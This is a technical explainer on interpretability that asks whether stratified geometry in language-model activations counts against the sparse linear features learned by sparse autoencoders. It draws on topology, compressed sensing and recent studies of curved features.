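# What Stratified Representation Geometry Implies for Sparse Autoencoders and Linear Feature Decompositions

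## What are linear features, sparse autoencoders and stratified spaces?

Neural networks compute with long lists of numbers whose meaning isn't obvious. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what those numbers represent. Many of its methods assume that a network represents a concept as a direction in a high-dimensional space, and combines concepts by adding their directions. The sparse autoencoder (SAE), a standard tool for extracting concepts from language models, relies on this assumption when it reconstructs each list of numbers as a weighted sum of directions.

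Other researchers, many of them using tools from topology, study the overall shape that a network's internal vectors form. Several of their studies suggest that the vectors lie on pieces of different dimension that meet one another, rather than on one smooth surface of fixed dimension. Mathematicians call this arrangement a stratified space. Whether both descriptions can be true depends on what each one claims, so this section starts with the definitions.

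### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a series of layers. At each layer, the model computes one vector per token, called the token's activation at that layer. Some image models do the same with small patches of a picture. An activation made of d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional activation space. The value of d is 768 in GPT-2 and 4,096 in the larger model Pythia-6.9B.

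The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in this space and combine by addition. The best-known illustration comes from word vectors: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and you land near "queen". The hypothesis owes its current popularity to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They call a property of the input, such as a dog snout in a picture, a feature, and they give each feature i a direction Wᵢ. When features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is

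x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

The hypothesis concerns only how feature strengths combine into an activation. Detecting a feature, such as a dog snout, may still take any amount of nonlinear computation. One argument for the hypothesis is that a typical layer starts by taking weighted sums of its input, so a neuron can pick out a feature in one step if the feature has its own direction.

Papers differ in how much they take the linear representation hypothesis to claim. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, which covers all features, from a weak version, which covers some. The strong version already has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be dismissed as a feature it doesn't cover. The survey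 recommends tying each claim to one model, one place in it, one feature and one dataset. A small model of the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Linear classifiers predicted whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% when they instead predicted whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

A d-dimensional space can hold only d directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with d. Superposition uses these extra directions to store more features than the space has dimensions. The drawback is that when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active too, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Interference does less harm when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. In their toy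 example, a tiny network has to store five features in two dimensions. When the features are almost always present, it stores the two most important at right angles and drops the rest. When features are absent 80% of the time, it stores four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stores all five, as a pentagon.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use an SAE to undo this packing. It is a small network that they train separately, on activations collected from the large one. In the notation of Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, it has an encoder and a decoder:

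f = σ(W_enc z + b_enc)

ẑ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here z is the activation, a vector of d numbers, and f is a longer list of h numbers, most of them zero. Each column of W_dec is a vector called an atom, and the set of all atoms is the dictionary. The decoder computes the reconstruction ẑ by multiplying each atom by its entry in f, summing the results and adding a constant vector b_dec. Only atoms with nonzero entries in f, called active atoms, contribute to the sum. The set of active atoms is the support, and its size is L0.

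Training adjusts all these weights to make a loss small:

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ·S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(f) penalizes many or large entries in f, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Training often includes another term to keep atoms from becoming permanently inactive.

The main variants differ in σ and in the penalty:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and charges for the sum of the remaining ones, which has the side effect of shrinking every active value.
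- JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it clears a threshold and leaves it unchanged if it does.
- TopK keeps the k largest values for each activation and needs no penalty at all.
- BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n activations, so that k is only an average and one token may use more atoms than another.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) replaces the batch rule with a fixed threshold after training, so that a token's active atoms do not depend on the other tokens in the batch.

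Low reconstruction error alone would be a weak test of such a model, so researchers also replace z with ẑ in the language model and measure how much worse it predicts text. On activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B, *Jumping Ahead* (2024) reports that JumpReLU SAEs match or outperform TopK SAEs on this measure at equal sparsity.

A poor score on these tests does not show that the features were nonlinear. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that each feature's strength can be read from the activation with a single weighted sum of its numbers. Suppose there are m possible features and at most k are active at once. Roughly k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough if any decoding procedure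 is allowed, but the dimension required for a linear decoder grows roughly with k². Adding a bias and a threshold to the linear decoder barely reduces this requirement, and an SAE's encoder is more or less a weighted sum with a bias and a threshold. So a one-layer encoder could fail to recover features even if the network adds them up linearly.

### Manifolds, strata and local dimension

An n-dimensional manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat n-dimensional space around every point, if stretching and bending are allowed but tearing and gluing are not. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold, and the surface of a ball is a two-dimensional one. A manifold can curve, but a connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. The manifold hypothesis, a common assumption in machine learning, is that real data lie close to a low-dimensional manifold.

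Suppose a straight line passes through a flat sheet, like a knitting needle through paper. The figure is one-dimensional around points on the line and two-dimensional around points on the sheet, except at the junction. Deleting the junction point from a small neighbourhood around it leaves three pieces, a ring of the sheet and a segment of the line on either side. Deleting a point from a line leaves two pieces, and deleting a point from a plane or any higher-dimensional space leaves one. No flat space leaves three, so the figure is not a manifold. Local homology makes this kind of check algebraic. At an ordinary point of a manifold it gives a single nonzero group, which has rank one. *Towards Stratification Learning through Homology Inference* (2010) has an example of a crossing point where the rank is three.

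A stratified space allows such junctions but keeps them under control. In the version that Curry, Lagasse and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game*, use, one builds the space X through a nested sequence of sets, called a filtration:

X₀ ⊆ X₁ ⊆ … ⊆ X_N = X

The points that each set Xᵢ adds to the previous set must form a collection of separate i-dimensional manifolds, called strata. For the needle and paper, X₀ is the junction point, X₁ is the whole needle, and X₂ is the needle and paper together. The strata are therefore the junction point, the two halves of the needle, and the paper without the junction point.

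The definition in *Unraveling the Localized Latents* (Li and Sarwate, 2025) also includes a rule about how strata meet. If a stratum comes arbitrarily close to a point without containing it, that point must belong to a stratum of lower dimension. The junction therefore needs its own stratum. If it belonged to the sheet of paper, each half of the needle would end in a stratum of higher dimension than its own.

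Curry and colleagues define the local dimension at a point as the largest dimension of any stratum that contains the point or comes arbitrarily close to it. The local dimension is two everywhere on the paper, including at the junction, even though the junction's own stratum has dimension zero. It is one everywhere else on the needle.

### Why researchers suspect strata

Real data come as scattered points, so we have to estimate their dimension. A common way is to count how many other points fall inside a ball of radius r around a given point. On an evenly sampled n-dimensional manifold, the count grows like rⁿ, so a plot of log count against log radius is a straight line with slope n. Around a point on the needle, the slope starts at one and increases abruptly when the ball first touches the paper.

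Robinson, Dey and Chiang turned this into a statistical test in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (NeurIPS 2025). They applied it to the token embeddings of four open models, which are the starting vectors a model stores for each token in its vocabulary. A significant change of slope around a token (p < 0.001) is evidence against a manifold. A significant increase is also evidence against a fiber bundle, a looser model in which a manifold carries a layer of small-scale noise. This noise adds dimensions at small radii, so it can make the slope fall as the ball grows but never rise.

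| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Fiber-bundle rejections | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, large radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

The manifold condition must hold at every point, so in principle a few dozen failures out of fifty thousand are enough to reject it. Several of the tokens that failed, such as "affect" and "monitor", have more than one meaning or grammatical role, which Robinson and colleagues suspect is one source of the irregularity. They caution that their test is valid only at scales below the one where a surface starts to bend back towards itself, so a rejection may point to a very sharply curved manifold instead of a true junction. Rejecting a manifold also does not establish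 what shape the data have. A stratified space is one candidate, which Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024) had already proposed for three of these four models in *The structure of the token space for large language models*.

The enormous small-radius dimensions are mostly an artefact, at least in GPT-2. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, points out that token tables contain a cluster of unusually short vectors near the origin. Two ordinary tokens at distance ρ from the origin, in unrelated directions, lie about 1.4ρ apart, but each lies only about ρ from the cluster. A growing ball around an ordinary token therefore contains few other tokens at first, then takes in the whole cluster almost at once, and the slope becomes as steep as it would be in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Quemy ran the released test on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens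 and got a median small-radius dimension of 507. Removing the shortest tenth of the vectors lowered the median to 41 and the share of tokens above 300 from 82% to zero.

The number of formal rejections barely changed, from three tokens before the trim to two after. A few real irregularities may survive, but without correction for the number of tests, a cutoff of one in a thousand produces about four rejections in 4,000 tokens by chance, and about fifty in GPT-2's full vocabulary. Robinson and colleagues state that the minimum p-values they report for each model do account for multiple testing, and GPT-2's is around 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is hard to attribute to chance. The many tokens just under the cutoff are weaker evidence. Quemy also split each table into regions of up to 800 tokens and found that, after the trim, their typical dimension was within about 10% of the whole table's. Regions of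 that size could contain small strata, but probably not large ones of clearly different dimension, so the case for strata in token tables is much weaker than the original numbers suggested.

The other much-cited case is a game-playing agent that Curry and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for good moves. The agent, a small transformer (the type of network behind language models), had to collect two coins in a room while avoiding moving spotlights. The researchers ran it 250 times, treated each of roughly 4,500 video frames as a point in the network's 256-dimensional space, and estimated local dimension by the same counting method. The estimates ranged from 6 to 21 and fell into four clusters. They tended to be low for simple scenes, such as the opening moments of a game, and high for rooms full of spotlights.

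They also tracked the dimension over time. In the two episodes they plot, it spikes around the moments when the agent collects a coin and when the agent seems undecided between going for a coin and fleeing a spotlight. They conjecture that strata correspond to different courses of action and that the spikes mark places where strata meet.

The idea is attractive, but the evidence for it is thin. The spikes were read by eye, and the estimates depend on the settings. Local dimension ran as high as 45 when the range of radii was fixed instead of the range of counts. Curry and colleagues also prove that for almost any increasing, piecewise linear log-count curve with whole-number slopes, some stratified space produces exactly that curve at one of its points. They offer this as support for the method, and it does show that strata can account for what they saw. It also means that a curve at a single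 point can be evidence against a manifold but almost never against strata.

### Token embeddings are not activations

The table of token embeddings is a finite set of points, one per vocabulary entry. Strictly speaking, such a set is a manifold of dimension zero, so claims about its dimension are about some larger shape that the points sample. The table stays the same whatever text the model reads, so the word "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. A few layers in, the two vectors differ, because each layer mixes in information from the surrounding text. These later vectors are called contextual activations, and there is no fixed list of them because every new text adds more. Researchers train most SAEs on contextual activations, usually from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to.

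Robinson and colleagues studied only the token embedding table, but they also prove that irregularities in the token space carry through to the output of a generic transformer, given a long enough context and enough output tokens. Under their small-radius dimension estimates, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B meet the theorem's conditions, while GPT-2 and Llemma-7B do not. Under the large-radius estimates, all four do. However, the theorem is about whole sequences of tokens and the model's collected output, not the activations at a single layer, which an SAE has to reconstruct. The survey by Lee and colleagues similarly argues that a result about linear features at one place in a network needs fresh evidence before anyone assumes it holds at another.

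*Less is More* (2025) provides some direct evidence about contextual activations. It estimates local dimension for 60,000 token activations from the last layer of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, using each activation's 128 nearest neighbours. The estimates vary widely between tokens. Further training on a set of dialogues clearly lowered them on that kind of dialogue but barely changed them on Reddit comments and Wikipedia text, which suggests that they track something about the model and its data. Li and Sarwate also found pieces of different dimension in last-layer activations, using a mixture of small dictionaries. However, the estimator in *Less is More* relies on the ratio between the distances to a point's two nearest neighbours, and short vectors distort this ratio in token tables. Quemy has so far examined only embedding tables and leaves the residual stream to later work.

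If local dimension varies across the activations used to train SAEs, does that count against sparse linear features? An SAE uses different atoms for different tokens, and in some variants different numbers of them, so a dictionary of straight directions might itself produce this variation. The variation might also be a sign that straight directions are the wrong building blocks.

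## Do sparse linear features already form a stratified space?

Sparse linear features already form a stratified space. Every possible SAE output lies in such a space, whatever data the SAE was trained on, and so do the activations of any network that builds them by adding a few feature directions at a time. The strata are defined by the number of active atoms. Linear features would therefore make local dimension vary from token to token, so evidence against them has to come from the shape of the strata and how they meet.

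### Counting active atoms

If an SAE has m atoms and uses at most k of them on any input, its code f, the list of atom strengths, has at most k nonzero entries. For each choice of k entries that may be nonzero, the possible codes fill a k-dimensional subspace spanned by the corresponding coordinate axes. There are C(m,k), or "m choose k", such choices, so the codes with at most k nonzero entries form a union of C(m,k) coordinate subspaces. *Structured Compressed Sensing* (Duarte and Eldar, 2011) describes sparse signals in the same way. With 16,384 atoms and 64 active, there are about 2⁶⁰⁰ subspaces. A training set of eight billion tokens has about 2³³ points, so almost none of these subspaces will contain one.

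Write Σᵢ for the codes with at most i nonzero entries. These sets are nested:

Σ₀ ⊆ Σ₁ ⊆ … ⊆ Σₖ

Σ₀ is the zero code, Σ₁ is the coordinate axes, and Σ₂ is the planes through pairs of axes. This filtration defines a stratified space if the points that Σᵢ adds to Σᵢ₋₁ form an i-dimensional manifold. Olikier, Gallivan and Absil (2023) prove this for nonnegative codes in *First-order optimization on stratified sets*. Suppose a code has exactly i active entries, the smallest with value a. Changing the code by less than a cannot bring any active entry to zero, so any nearby code with exactly i active entries has the same ones active. Those i entries can vary freely while the rest stay at zero, so around this code the stratum is a piece of flat i-dimensional space.

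Sparse codes also satisfy the rule about how strata meet. Activating one more entry moves a code to a higher stratum, but the new code can be arbitrarily close to the old one if that entry is small enough. So each stratum comes arbitrarily close to every point in the lower strata, but not to any point in the higher ones.

Most SAEs allow only nonnegative strengths, which turns each subspace into a cone. Two atoms give the wedge between two rays, and three give a solid cone with three flat sides. If one atom's strength falls to zero, the code lands on a face of the cone, which belongs to a lower-dimensional stratum. Many wedges share each ray, like pages along the spine of a book. Points on a ray where three or more wedges meet have no flat neighbourhood, so the whole figure is not a manifold.

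JumpReLU SAEs are a partial exception. An active feature's strength must exceed its threshold, so each cone stops short of its faces and the pieces do not touch.

### Through the decoder

The decoder maps flat pieces to flat pieces, and b_dec shifts them all by the same vector. Different strata may overlap after decoding, because the decoder maps 16,384 code dimensions to far fewer, such as GPT-2's 768.

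If two codes f and g give the same activation, the decoder sends their difference f − g to zero. Each code has at most k nonzero entries, so the difference has at most 2k. If every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent, meaning that no atom in the set is a weighted sum of the others, the difference must be zero and f equals g. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* states the same condition for recovering sparse signals in general. The condition requires at least 2k dimensions, or 128 for k = 64, and atoms drawn at random in 768 dimensions would satisfy it with probability one. Because there are finitely many sets of 2k atoms, under this condition the decoder can shrink the distance between two codes by at most a fixed factor. The strata therefore keep their dimensions and junctions in activation space.

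Trained dictionaries can break the condition. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs with positive strengths often learn an atom together with its near opposite. An atom at strength 3 plus its exact opposite at strength 1 gives the same activation as the first atom alone at strength 2. This causes no problem if the SAE never activates both atoms at once, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

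Independence also says nothing about noise. Atoms can be independent and still so nearly dependent that a small error moves an activation from one stratum to another. The restricted isometry property is the noise-tolerant version. Write D for the matrix of atoms. The property requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with up to a set number of nonzero entries, with δ below one. In words, the decoder roughly preserves the length of every sparse code. If the property holds for codes with up to 2k entries, and two codes with k entries each reconstruct an activation to within an error ε, then the codes differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). For δ = 0.5 that is less than 3ε. As δ approaches one the bound becomes useless, and noise can hide which stratum an activation came from. *Sampling and reconstructing signals from a union of linear subspaces* (2009) extends this kind of guarantee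 from sparse codes to any union of subspaces.

Nobody can check the property directly for a large dictionary because there are too many sets of atoms to test. Nelson and colleagues check only the combinations that arise when they merge the supports of two codes the SAE produces, and report that their trained dictionaries approximately pass. They also prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct inputs equally accurately but choose different supports on a non-negligible share of them. With such a dictionary, the stratum an SAE assigns to a token depends as much on the encoder as on the network.

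The limit on one-layer encoders that Garg and colleagues found remains even with a good dictionary. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) study features that are either on or off, using an encoder that computes one weighted sum per feature, plus a bias and a ReLU. For dictionaries whose atoms are as evenly spread as possible, they derive the exact maximum number of features that can be active if the encoder must recover every support, meaning every set of active features. With 16,384 such atoms in 768 dimensions, the maximum is 14, whereas linear independence could in principle allow 384. If supports are chosen at random, the same kind of encoder can handle far more active features, on the order of d/log m for m atoms in d dimensions. A standard SAE encoder can therefore fail to tell distinct strata apart.

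### Three directions in a plane

A tiny example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues shows how much depends on the number of active atoms. Take three atoms of length one in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another:

u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), u₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

They think of the atoms as red, green and blue, and of an activation as a mixture of colours.

If at most one atom is active and strengths are positive, the activations form three rays that meet at the origin. Removing the origin leaves three pieces, as removing the junction does in the needle-and-paper example, so the figure is not a manifold. Its strata are the origin and the three rays with the origin removed.

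If two atoms can be active at once, mixtures of red and green fill the 120-degree sector between their rays, and the other two pairs fill the other two sectors. Together the sectors cover the plane, which is an ordinary two-dimensional manifold. The code still has strata, namely the origin, the three rays and the three open sectors, but the shape of the data does not show them. Only a change in density, such as a concentration of points along the rays, could reveal where they are.

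The codes remain unique even though the three atoms are linearly dependent. Because u₁ + u₂ + u₃ = 0, the only way to change a code without changing the activation is to add the same amount to all three strengths. A code with at most two active atoms has at least one strength at zero, so adding a positive amount would activate all three atoms, and subtracting would make a strength negative. Positivity can therefore keep codes distinct when the independence condition fails. If all three atoms can be active, codes are no longer unique. For example, a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) has the same activation as a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3).

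### Why varying dimension is weak evidence

The needle through a sheet of paper can also be built from sparse linear features. Let two atoms span the plane of the paper, and let a third point out of it along the needle. If the third atom is never active together with either of the other two, the activations form a flat wedge and a ray that touch at one point. Adding the opposite of each atom, under the same rule, gives the full sheet and needle. The local dimension is two on the paper and one on the needle, and every activation is a weighted sum of fixed directions.

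The local dimension varies because of the rule that some atoms never occur together. If every combination of up to k atoms occurred, every lower stratum would lie at the edge of some k-dimensional one, and the local dimension, as Curry and colleagues define it, would be k everywhere, even at the origin. Signal processing has long used models that exclude some combinations. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Compressed Sensing Wireless ECG Systems* (2014), for example, describes signal models that keep only some of the C(m,k) subspaces, because the large coefficients of real signals tend to occur in patterns.

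Finite data also make the estimates vary. An estimator uses only the points near a given activation, and if few of those have extra features active, the estimate is low. This would explain the game-playing agent's low estimates in simple scenes, which probably activate fewer features.

L0 is only an upper limit on the local dimension of a stratum. A feature that is always either off or on at one fixed strength adds a jump but no direction in which the activation can vary smoothly, and two features whose strengths always rise together add only one dimension. A measured dimension of 10 is therefore compatible with 64 active atoms.

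### What the linear picture does predict

The sparse linear model still makes claims that data could contradict:

- Strata are flat. Activations with the same support lie in one flat subspace, and nothing ties the strengths of their active atoms together. The evidence against this would be activations that share a support but keep to a curve inside that subspace, with strengths that obey a rule such as x₁² + x₂² = 1.
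- Strata share atoms. Two supports with s atoms in common give strata that meet along an s-dimensional face, and all the strata together draw on one list of m directions. Strata that each need directions of their own, found nowhere else, would contradict this.
- Strata are closed under rescaling. Halving every strength leaves the support unchanged, so the point halfway between an activation and b_dec belongs to the same stratum. A ring of activations with nothing inside it would count against this.
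- Most combinations of atoms have a stratum. Features that come and go independently should turn up in almost every small grouping somewhere in the data. The contrary finding would be a short list of recurring combinations, with most pairs and triples of atoms never active together.

Flatness is the most telling of these, because a sum of independent directions cannot explain a curved stratum. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes the dimension of a feature's manifold from the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains it. A circle has dimension one but needs a two-dimensional subspace, and a gap between the two dimensions indicates curvature, or at least strengths that depend on one another. Good reconstruction by an SAE would not show that a stratum is flat, because an SAE can cover a curved surface with many flat patches,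 as Nelson and colleagues illustrate. One way to tell is to reduce the tolerated error. Approximating a circle with straight segments takes ten times as many segments to cut the error a hundredfold, whereas a flat stratum needs the same atoms at any error.

Small subspaces of a high-dimensional space rarely overlap by chance, so the prediction about sharing is a strong one. *Axiomatizing Neural Networks via Pursuit of Subspaces* (Yamaç, Duman et al., 2026) gives the standard rule that when two surfaces cross in general position, their codimensions (the number of dimensions each one lacks) add up. Two 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space each lack 704 dimensions, and the sum of 1,408 exceeds 768, so unrelated subspaces of this size meet only at the origin. A ten-dimensional overlap between two strata would therefore be unlikely to arise by chance. Such overlaps can also help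 identify individual atoms, as a later section discusses. If all 16,384 atoms were equally common, only about one pair of tokens in five would share any atom, so the useful comparisons for finding overlaps are between tokens with related content.

The prediction about combinations can be tested only for small groups of atoms. In a billion tokens with 64 active atoms each, the average pair of atoms would appear together about 15,000 times and the average triple about 57 times. The average group of four would appear about 0.2 times, so its absence would not be informative. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) checked a related claim on a small scale in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They added an image model's vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the vector for a picture of both. Ten further examples showed the same pattern in the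 model's vectors but not in the raw pixels.

Missing combinations would be stronger evidence against independent features than against linear ones, as the needle and the paper show. They would still matter in practice, because Nelson and colleagues' proof that an SAE's atoms are recoverable requires a weaker form of this prediction: each atom must appear in varied combinations with other atoms, and no two atoms may always occur together.

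Rescaling is the weakest of the four tests because it requires knowing the right origin and because a feature might never occur at low strength. JumpReLU SAEs rule out low strengths by design.

### Noise and always-active features

Real activations are not exactly sparse. Duarte and Eldar describe compressible signals, whose coefficients, sorted by size, shrink according to a power law without reaching zero. Keeping the largest k gives a good approximation, but no k separates signal from noise. This affects estimates of a stratum's dimension that count neighbours in a growing ball. At radii below the noise level, the count reflects every direction in which the noise varies, and at radii above the weakest active strength, it includes points from neighbouring strata. A clear estimate needs a gap between these two levels, which a power law does not provide.

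Sampling also makes the estimate mix several strata. With 2⁶⁰⁰ possible supports, two tokens will seldom have exactly the same 64 atoms active, so a token's nearest neighbours mostly come from other strata that share some of its atoms.

A feature that is active on every token with varying strength adds one dimension to every stratum, so every pair of strata shares at least one direction. Adding such a feature to the three rays at 120 degrees, pointing out of their plane, turns each ray into a flat strip. The three strips meet along a line, so the junction remains but is no longer a single point. Twenty always-active features would give every pair of strata a twenty-dimensional overlap, even if they had nothing else in common. A model with separate directions for each region and one common background would then pass a sharing test that doesn't account for the background. If the extra feature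 instead has a nearly constant strength, it looks like part of b_dec, and a rescaling test that doesn't correct for this shrinks activations towards the wrong point.

Removing the always-active directions before comparing strata would help, but it requires deciding which directions count as always active. That decision is arbitrary for features present on 60% or 90% of tokens.

### The common ancestor

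The idea that data lie on many flat pieces is older than SAEs, and much of the work on it comes from signal processing and computer vision. Images of one face under changing light lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, as do the paths that points on one rigid moving object trace through a video. Images of several faces, or paths from several moving objects, therefore lie near a union of subspaces. Subspace clustering means finding those subspaces, and which data points belong to each, without labels.

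*Sparse Subspace Clustering* (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2012) groups data points by subspace without learning a dictionary, using the data points themselves as the dictionary. The method first writes each point as a weighted sum of the other points, choosing weights whose absolute values have the smallest possible total. This favours sums with few terms, and a point in a d-dimensional subspace needs only about d others if they all come from that subspace. In an example with three planes in three-dimensional space and ten points on each, the method represents a point with two others from its own plane. The method then links every point to the ones in its sum and splits the resulting network into clusters. In principle, the user doesn't have to specify the number of subspaces in advance, and the subspaces can have different dimensions. Elhamifar and Vidal prove that the first step succeeds under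 certain conditions on how the subspaces are arranged and how the data spread within them.

They also survey earlier methods. K-subspaces alternates between assigning each point to its nearest subspace and refitting the subspaces. Mixtures of probabilistic PCA work similarly, with a Gaussian distribution on each subspace, and are closely related to mixtures of factor analyzers. Both methods generally need the number and dimensions of the subspaces in advance and are sensitive to initialization.

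SAEs come from sparse coding, another branch of the same family, which learns one list of atoms and lets every small group of them define a subspace. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the SAE as the same mathematical template applied to activations instead of images or audio. Researchers applied sparse coding to word vectors years before SAEs became popular. Klindt and colleagues recount a 2015 experiment in which people tried to spot the word that did not belong in a group. Participants succeeded 57% of the time with groups taken from the raw vectors and 71% with groups taken from sparse codes.

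The two branches differ mainly in how they use their parameters. If each piece is 64-dimensional, 16,384 vectors can provide separate bases for 256 subspaces. Used as one shared dictionary, the same vectors define about 2⁶⁰⁰ subspaces, one for each choice of 64 atoms. The separate subspaces can each have any orientation, whereas the dictionary's subspaces share atoms, so their orientations are not independent.

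*Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces* (2008) models each signal as lying in a sum of k subspaces chosen from a list of m. This model includes both ordinary sparse coding, where every subspace on the list is a line, and subspace clustering, where k is one. Between these extremes, a signal combines a few blocks of several dimensions each, which is the idea behind today's block-sparse featurizers. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines the two approaches by applying a form of K-subspaces to the atoms of a trained SAE, looking for groups of atoms that together encode one variable.

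All of these models use flat pieces. Yamaç and colleagues extend sparse representation to unions of smooth curved manifolds, where each flat subspace only approximates a curved piece locally.

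## What does a sparse autoencoder do with a curved or multidimensional feature?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually splits a curved or multidimensional feature across many atoms. Although each atom is a single direction, several together can reconstruct a curve or a surface accurately. But the SAEs that researchers have examined use far more atoms than the geometry requires, and no single atom represents the whole feature. How much the feature is split depends on its shape, the number of atoms that may be active, and the sparsity penalty.

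### Sums of curved pieces

To allow for curvature, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, replace the directions of the linear representation hypothesis with low-dimensional manifolds. In their additive mixture of manifolds, an activation x is a sum of points from a few of them:

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the manifolds i in S

Here S is the small set of manifolds active on the input, mᵢ is a point on the i-th manifold, and fᵢ is a smooth map from that manifold into activation space. If every manifold is a ray, each term is a strength times a fixed direction, and the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

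A helix is one-dimensional but needs a three-dimensional subspace, whereas a circle needs only two dimensions. From here on, k is the dimension of the subspace, and L0 is the number of active atoms. Superposition occurs when the k values of all the manifolds add up to more than the dimension of activation space. The model also produces strata, one for each choice of S, but these can curve. Bhalla and colleagues use the model as a concrete case in which they can define success exactly, and they do not claim that networks follow it.

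### Curved features in language models

The best-known examples are circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used SAEs to help find circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

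Bhalla and colleagues looked for more curved or multidimensional features in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote prompts that differ only in the value of one concept, such as the age in "They are 30 years old". They then took the last token's activation from each prompt and plotted these activations along the directions in which they vary most.

| Concept | Number of prompts | Shape |
|---|---|---|
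| Day of the week | 420 | Circle |
| Year | 199 | Helix |
| Colour | About 900 | Paraboloid (a bowl), with hue running around it |
| Temperature | 150 | Line |
| Age | 99 | Line |

A "line" here is one-dimensional but can be curved. A straight line would be an ordinary linear feature. Moving an activation gradually from one value to the next also changed the model's predictions gradually, so the shapes are not just an artefact of the plots.

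Weekdays are a weaker example of a curved feature than they look. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted a closed curve through the average activations of the seven days in the same model. Early in the network, they moved an activation around this curve at constant speed. Later layers barely responded near each weekday but responded sharply in between. They also analysed 32,799 pieces of web text ending in a weekday. After they removed the shift that the preceding text adds to all seven days alike, the activations fell into seven clusters with little between them. Sentences that hedged between two days moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than along the curve from one day to the other.

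If the weekdays were seven spokes in one plane, they would be seven ordinary linear features in superposition, much like the pentagon in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. An SAE with one atom per weekday would then describe the data correctly instead of breaking up a curve. Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate a discrete state, and they did not test continuous concepts. Continuous concepts such as colour and temperature are therefore better test cases for curvature.

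### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold.

- Capture: a fixed group of at most k atoms reconstructs every point on the manifold to within a chosen error. The same atoms serve everywhere, and the position on the manifold shows up in their strengths.
- Shattering: each atom is active only on its own patch. Moving along the manifold turns one atom off and the next one on, so a longer curve needs more atoms. Some neurons in the hippocampus work like this, each becoming active when an animal is in one particular place.
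- Dilution: several partly redundant atoms are active at each point, and this set changes gradually along the manifold. The total number of atoms is often ten times k or more.

Capture, shattering and dilution are all compatible with low reconstruction error. Capture is the easiest to interpret, because a small group of atoms represents the whole manifold, and a researcher who has found the group has found the feature. Shattering is harder to interpret, but each patch of the manifold still has its own atom. Dilution is the hardest, because no patch has its own atom and no small group of atoms represents the whole manifold.

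### When a small group of atoms is enough

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible under certain conditions. Let μ be the dictionary's coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two of its atoms. Suppose that:

- the manifold lies in a k-dimensional flat subspace;
- some k atoms in the dictionary span exactly that subspace;
- μ is less than 1/(2k − 1);
- the SAE's reconstruction error on the manifold is at most λ.

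Then an ideal sparse decoder that uses this dictionary captures the manifold, with an error proportional to λ. The ideal decoder is orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks the atom that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what remains. The proof uses a classical guarantee that this procedure picks only atoms from the right group when the dictionary is incoherent enough.

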